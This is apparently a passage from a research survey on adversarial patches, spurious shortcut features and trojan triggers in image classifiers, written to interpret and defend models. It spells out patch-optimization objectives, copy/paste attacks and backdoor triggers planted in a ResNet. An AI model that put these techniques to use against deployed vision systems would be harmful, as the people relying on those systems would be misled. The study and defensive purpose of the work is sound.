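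Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, ran that kind of test across ImageNet. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object itself is absent. They first split each class score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into separate contributions:

z_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Here z_k(x) is the logit of class k for image x, and each α measures one way in which the training photographs of that class vary. For "hummingbird", one contribution responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The researchers made a feature visualization for each contribution, starting from plain gray, and examined it next to the training photographs where that contribution was highest. They marked the contribution as spurious if the visualization and the photographs mostly showed something other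 than the class and the network responded to that part. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes after about 13 hours of inspection.

They then searched for real photographs that contain the feature without the object. Four networks, three of them with no adversarial training, labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". The networks even labeled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. They seem to have learned to identify "puck" by hockey players and the edge of the rink, because the puck is often too small to see.

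The collection overstates how often networks make these errors, since the researchers kept only photographs that at least some of the networks had misclassified. As a check, they gathered ten photographs for each of three features without using any network to select them. The adversarially trained network labeled 6 of the 10 feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the 10 canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the 10 American flags "flagpole". The samples are small, but they suggest the errors are common even without selection.

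Neuhaus and colleagues scored networks by the chance that a real photograph of a class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance level. The score averaged 0.851 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.630 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was also used to find the features, which might explain its low score, but another adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 0.651. Resistance to faint changes therefore doesn't protect a network from shortcuts, and may make it depend on them more.

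Training data clearly affected the scores. A vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.917 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the extra labels help because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as "flag". They saw no clear trend among architectures, and transformers had no strong advantage. A network with a high score can still make many errors. One large network scored 0.93 on "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the test photographs that showed only handwriting.

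If patches relied on these features, they might show a red feeder for hummingbird, graffiti for freight car, and a forearm for dumbbell. These would all fit into a small square, but a canal or a storefront would not, so patches might show no sign of such scenery even when the network depends on it.

In the published examples from Metzen and colleagues, the recognizable objects are the targets themselves (a police van, a ladybug, an orange and a salamander), not things found near them. This may be partly because people look for the target. Someone who knows that it is a toaster will notice the slots and may overlook a slice of bread. The "hair spray" patch from Pintor and colleagues is a better place to look for shortcut cues, because Neuhaus and colleagues found a harmful spurious feature for that class. One could paste a similar patch into photographs and use their formula to measure directly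 how much of the rise in the logit comes from the spurious feature.

### Watermarks

Some ImageNet shortcuts have nothing to do with the photographed scene. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes watermarks in Chinese characters, usually in the center of the image, on training photographs of several classes, including "carton". Earlier research had found that a widely used VGG-16 uses features of these watermarks to recognize cartons.

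Watermarks are the most patch-like of these cues because they are small, cover whatever is beneath them, and look much the same on every photograph. A carton patch against this VGG-16 could therefore consist of strokes that resemble Chinese characters, without showing a box. People could see the strokes clearly, and some could read them, but they would have little reason to answer "carton".

The closest published case is a universal perturbation, rather than a patch, from Ye and colleagues. Its dominant class is "carton", and they don't mention any writing in it. The patches in ImageNet-Patch can't settle the question either, because none of them targets "carton". Brown and colleagues included VGG16 among their five networks, but a patch that has to work on all five can't depend on a watermark that only one of them has learned.

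## Testing what a patch says about a model

A few dark strokes on a carton patch would probably look like Chinese characters to someone who knows about the watermarks on the carton photographs, but might look like the folded edges of a box to someone who doesn't. Both readings are guesses about what the network responds to, and looking at the patch for longer won't settle which is right. But they imply different results on other images. If the network responds to the characters, pasting Chinese writing into a photograph of a dog should raise the carton logit, while pasting in a bare cardboard edge should do little.

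Testing an interpretation of a patch means using it to predict how the network will treat new inputs, then checking the prediction. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues found stripes like a barber pole's in patches that target "barbershop", and a particular type of skin in patches that target "bikini". Both interpretations are plausible, since barber poles hang outside barbershops and photographs of bikinis show a lot of skin. But the researchers offer them only as simple examples and don't test them on new images. The patches could work through what the paper calls "hidden motifs", which people don't notice in the visible content. The researchers do test a few other interpretations, using ordinary photographs.

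### Patches from an image generator

A reading is easier to test if the patch contains things that have names. Patches optimized pixel by pixel often contain fine speckle and no clear objects, so Casper and colleagues optimized inside an image generator instead. BigGAN draws a picture in a series of steps, each of which passes a set of activations to the next. The optimization changes the activations at one step and leaves the generator's weights alone, and the later steps turn the change into a new object, shape or coloring. The objective is

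minimize over δ: E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R]

Here δ is the change to the activations, C is the network under attack, and L is its cross-entropy loss for the target class y. The operator A produces the patch and pastes it into the photograph as in Brown and colleagues' formula, with the same x, t and l. Apart from R, the objective is the same as theirs, with δ in place of the patch's pixels.

R always includes a smoothness penalty, written TV. For some patches, the researchers add three terms that disguise the patch as something other than its target:

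R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·L_real + λ₃·H − λ₄·L_target

The λs are fixed weights, and the other terms work as follows:

- L_real is low when BigGAN's discriminator, a network that learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, takes the patch for a photograph.
- H is the entropy of a second classifier's probabilities for the patch alone. It is 0 when one class gets all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally, so this term favors patches that look clearly like one thing.
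- L_target is the second classifier's loss for the target class. Because of the minus sign, the optimization favors patches that this classifier does not label as the target.

The second classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which made the patches easier to interpret. The attacked network was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the patches covered 1/16 of the image.

As with any learned prior, some of what people see in a patch may come from BigGAN rather than the network under attack. Testing with real photographs helps because BigGAN generated none of their content.

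### A traffic light and a bee

Casper and colleagues tested their readings with copy/paste attacks, in which someone pastes an ordinary picture of one thing into another image so that the classifier reports an unrelated class. The best-known case starts with photographs of bees and targets "fly":

1. Optimize several patches that make the network label bee photographs "fly", without the disguise terms.
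2. Look through the patches for something that they share and that resembles a natural object.
3. Find ordinary pictures of that object and paste them into photographs of bees.
4. Run the network on the results.

A patch optimized pixel by pixel for the same pair of classes had fine patterns but no coherent object. The generator's patches contained colored circles, which suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light into the paper's example photograph, the network's output changed from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%.

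This supports the reading, because few people would have guessed that a traffic light makes a model more likely to classify a bee as a fly, and the pasted picture has none of the patterns that optimization could have hidden in a patch. It is less clear which property of the traffic light matters, because the picture also includes a dark casing and whatever surrounds the light.

The photograph's label may also have been easy to flip. Suppose that "fly" had 10% before the change. The bee logit then led by ln(0.55 / 0.10) ≈ 1.7. Afterward, "bee" had at most 3%, so the fly logit led by at least 3.5, and the traffic light had shifted the gap by at least 5.2. A shift of 5.2 would not flip the label of a photograph that gets 99% for "bee" and 0.1% for "fly", because the bee logit leads by 6.9 there.

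This interpretation also holds only for photographs of bees. The "fly" patches looked different when the researchers optimized them on photographs of traffic lights. In another attack, a blue object pasted into photographs of Indian elephants moved the label toward "African elephant". The researchers then made ordinary feature visualizations of these classes, with no background photograph. They saw limited evidence of traffic lights in the "fly" visualizations, and no more blue in the "African elephant" ones than in the "Indian elephant" ones.

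Bees and flies share many features, so a patch that only has to work on bees can use any feature that shifts the output from one class to the other. The tested claim is that colored circles in a photograph of a bee push the output toward "fly". This doesn't imply that the network represents flies as looking like traffic lights. Universal patches such as the toaster sticker have to work on all kinds of backgrounds and can't exploit the target's similarity to one particular class, so their content should be closer to the visualizations.

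### The choice of examples

The published evidence for the copy/paste attacks is weak. For each attack, the paper shows only the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted picture raised the target class's confidence most. The average confidences before and after cover only those six. If all six changed their label, the success rate on all 50 photographs could be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

For most of the attacks, the researchers allowed themselves to try ten natural pictures. If an arbitrary picture, unrelated to the reading, had a 10% chance of producing six impressive photographs out of 50, the chance that at least one of ten would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real chance is unknown because the paper reports no comparison with unrelated pictures. That comparison would matter because anything pasted over a bee may hide part of it.

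A person also chose the motifs. Someone who looks through patches for natural objects will tend to find some, and Casper and colleagues don't say how many interpretations they considered and dropped. They call their evaluation a proof of concept and say later work should be more rigorous.

### Baseballs and sharks

An earlier article had already reported copy/paste results on many more photographs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built maps of what InceptionV1 responds to. They ran one million training photographs through the network, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and arranged the records on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. They then divided the plane into cells, averaged the records in each cell and made a feature visualization of the average. To estimate how much a record h supports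 class c, they computed

attribution to c = h · ∇ₕz_c

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which raising it would raise the logit of c, and adds up the results. Comparing the attributions of two classes shows which cells separate them.

For "grey whale" and "great white shark", the comparison showed a cell that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues therefore predicted that a baseball would make the network classify a whale as a shark. When they added a small picture of one to a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark". As they enlarged the baseball, the label changed to "baseball".

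In the same way, Carter and colleagues found that the network seems to recognize a scuba diver's air tank with a detector that it also uses for "steam locomotive". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan pushed the output toward "wok", but less strongly. The noodle cells had a smaller difference in attribution between the two classes, which could explain the weaker effect. Carter and colleagues offered this explanation only after seeing the result, but attributions could also be used to predict an attack's strength in advance. Casper and colleagues did not try to predict how strong each attack would be.

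They then tested ten pasted pictures for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The model reclassified about two in five photographs as the target class, or about one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the picture. They also pasted in random noise to check whether covering part of the original object was enough to cause the change. Noise is a weak control because it doesn't look like an object. A plain white ball would have been a better test of whether the stitching matters.

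Carter and colleagues write that optimized adversarial patches are far more effective than the pictures they pasted in. The gap has at least two possible explanations. A patch may exaggerate the same cue, or it may also contain cues that nobody has named. Pasting in a picture of a baseball can show that the network responds to something baseballs have, but not that this response accounts for most of a patch's effect. Carter and colleagues also caution that they tested only one network and that many class comparisons did not produce a picture that worked.

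### Searching for pictures automatically

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, is short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". It takes a source class, such as "envelope", and a target class, such as "carton", and runs as follows:

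1. Optimize 30 generator-based patches that turn the source class into the target class, and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through a ResNet-18, and record the activations in the layer just before the class scores.
3. Pick the 300 pictures whose activations are most similar to those of any patch, leaving out pictures for which the target class is among the network's top ten.
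4. Paste each picture into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten pictures that raise the target's confidence most.

SNAFUE measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. It first multiplies each unit's response by 1 − cv, where cv is the standard deviation of the unit's response across the ten patches, divided by its average. A unit with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and a unit with cv above 1 gets a weight of 0. The weights emphasize what the patches have in common, which is what a person would look for in the manual version.

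SNAFUE found working pictures for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew from earlier work, and in most cases the pictures had features like those people had found. These results support the earlier interpretations better than the original examples do, because they involved no human selection and came from a different network from those used for the bee and the whale. The researchers left out a tenth attack, which was supposed to make a network classify a traffic light as a fly, because the original examples had not worked.

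Next, they ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of similar classes. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was the source in five pairs, with the five classes that the network most often confused it with as targets. Of the 50,000 pictures this produced, 3,451 (6.9%) made the network classify at least half of the photographs as the target class. In a control that used pieces cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% did. Pictures of other things worked about two-thirds as often as pictures of the target. The true share for unrelated pictures is lower, because the filter in step 3 let some near-targets through. For example, it accepted pictures of African elephants in a search for pictures that make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant.

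Many of the pictures suggested simple interpretations. Cats led the network to classify envelopes as cartons, and young children led it to classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. Other errors seem to come from how the network represents images. For example, black and white birds produced "killer whale", parallel lines produced "spatula", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab".

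### Unrelated classes

SNAFUE was much less effective for classes that have little in common. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related targets, such as "street sign" and "fire engine". The generator-based patches usually fooled the model on more than half of the photographs. Only one of the 1,000 natural pictures chosen to match those patches did.

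Of these tests, this one comes closest to the task of a universal patch, which must make a model label bananas, dogs and notebooks as toasters. The failure could mean that the interpretations are wrong and the patches work through something the matching pictures lack. It could also mean that the patches contain natural cues in a stronger form than any photograph does. Whether the label changes is too crude a measure to separate these explanations, because a cue can affect the model's output without changing the label.

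The toaster logit would be more informative. Suppose again that a scene gives "banana" a logit of 10 and "toaster" a logit of 6, and that someone pastes in a picture of two dark slots in chrome. If the toaster logit rises to 9, the label is still "banana", but the probability of "toaster" rises from about 2% to 27%. Unrelated pictures should not have that effect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell did not report logits, but weak effects were common, with 54% of the 1,000 pictures producing the target class in at least one photograph.

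People could not interpret the pictures that some searches returned. When SNAFUE searched for things that make a model classify a redbone as a vizsla, another breed of brown dog, it returned pictures with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Each of these appeared in several pictures, so it was unclear which one mattered. The pictures for turning a damselfly into a dragonfly had no visible common theme. An attempt to automate the interpretation had mixed results. A captioning program described each picture and ChatGPT summarized the captions. This worked for the cats and the children, but the summary for the parallel lines had no clear theme.

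### Tests with a known answer

In all of these experiments, nobody knows in advance what the network has learned. A reading that fails may be wrong, or the pasted picture may have been a poor example of the cue. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their trojan experiment, because they had planted the associations themselves. The 12 trojans were of three kinds:

| Kind of trigger | How the researchers planted it | Example | Images changed by the trigger |
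|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 training images and relabeled them | Strawberry on a red wolf gives "goose" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Repainted 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture | Elephant skin on any image gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Relabeled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained an object | A donut gives "spoonbill" | 31% to 43% |

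For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked wrong options that resembled the trigger in color or meaning, which makes a lucky match by color less likely. The nine methods fell into three groups:

| Average result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Best, but none above 49% | Two kinds of generator-based patch; SNAFUE; one kind of feature visualization of the target class |
| Middle | Ordinary adversarial patches; the same kind of visualization aimed at units inside the network |
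| Worst | TABOR, a method for reconstructing triggers; two visualizations optimized through spatial frequencies |

Generator-based patches helped people identify the triggers better than ordinary patches did, which supports the choice of BigGAN for making readable patches. People scored highest when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, though the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. People could not identify the style triggers with any method, so a patch that works through a general style rather than an object may be very hard to read correctly, even for someone choosing from eight options.

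The study also tested 16 methods for finding which parts of an image affect a model's output. The researchers used each method to map the important pixels in images with a planted patch, then compared the maps with the patch's actual position. Most methods did not reliably beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, did so consistently. This supports testing the parts of an adversarial patch the same way, though occlusion has trouble with very small or very large features and with sets of features that work together.

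Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training, because networks learn the triggers unusually strongly. But they do not take failure as strong evidence that a method is useless, because multiple choice is a narrow test and they used only 12 triggers.

### Guesses without a list

The same network contained four more trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. In the 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues invited entrants to find them by any means, with no list of options. All four triggers were natural objects:

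| Target class | Planted trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | TextCAVs | FEUD | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

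The two perfect scores came from very different methods. RFLA-Gen2 trains a BigGAN generator to draw patches that produce the target class. TextCAVs ranks words by how strongly they affect the target class's score, without using pictures of the trigger, then keeps the words that have more effect on the trojaned network than on an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison gives it a large advantage, but the same comparison isn't possible for a toaster patch, because there is no copy of the ordinary network without its shortcuts.

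Some of the wrong guesses may still describe the network correctly. Photographs of punching bags probably often include boxing gloves, so the network may well use gloves as a cue for "punching bag", even though nobody planted that association. A barrel is also shaped like a drum. Prototype Generation, which optimizes whole images for a class, similarly reports that simply maximizing the class's logit tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and obscure the trojan. The competition counts such findings as mistakes, but they would matter to someone who wants to know what a toaster patch contains.

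### Checking patches against a network's internal features

SNAFUE already compares patches with photographs inside the network, but only as lists of activations in one layer, where a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to split activations into features that are easier to name. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations h as a sum

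h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where b is a constant, the dₖ are fixed directions learned from many images, and the aₖ measure how strongly each feature is present. The training penalizes nonzero values of aₖ, so only a few features are active for any one image. If one of them responds to chrome surfaces, a researcher could check whether the toaster patch activates it.

The name given to a feature is also only an interpretation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features in CLIP's vision transformers, which mix information from across the whole image. They found that the part of the image where a feature is active is often not the part that activates it. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so the researchers call it a "roaring face" feature. They confirmed their explanations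 by inserting selected tiles of an image and checking whether the feature's activity rose or fell as expected.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that identifies aircraft types. Blurring the regions that selected features pointed to reduced the evidence for the network's answer more than blurring random regions did. However, the features only partly matched aircraft parts, depended on context, and did not act as clean, separate causes of the output. The same would probably be true of a "chrome" feature in an ImageNet classifier.

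The most recent work on adversarial patches uses internal features as a defense. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) intervenes in the activations of vision-language-action models, which control robots, and measures how well the robot does its task with and without a patch in view. This defense builds on earlier work in which suppressing particular features in CLIP's vision transformer reduced the effect of misleading written words. The same intervention could test the CLIP patches that contain legible text. If suppressing the features for writing stops a patch from working, the text matters. A defense doesn't need to identify what a patch depicts, because it can succeed by suppressing a feature that signals an unnatural object.

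Nobody seems to have used sparse autoencoder features to trace how universal patches affect ImageNet classifiers. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on a classifier's activations for photographs, paste the toaster patch into many scenes and list the features that become more active. Setting each of these features to zero in turn would show how much it contributes to the rise in the toaster logit. If the patch normally raises the logit by 9 points, but by only 3 when a chrome feature is set to zero, that feature accounts for most of the effect. The researcher could then paste in ordinary pictures of chrome and check whether they also activate the feature and raise the logit.

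The autoencoder might also describe the patch badly because it was trained only on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations pass through most of a network differently from photographs, and patches could do the same. The experiment can detect this by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation and running the remaining layers. If most of the patch's effect disappears, the patch works largely through activity that photographs rarely produce, and the names of the features would explain little of its effect.
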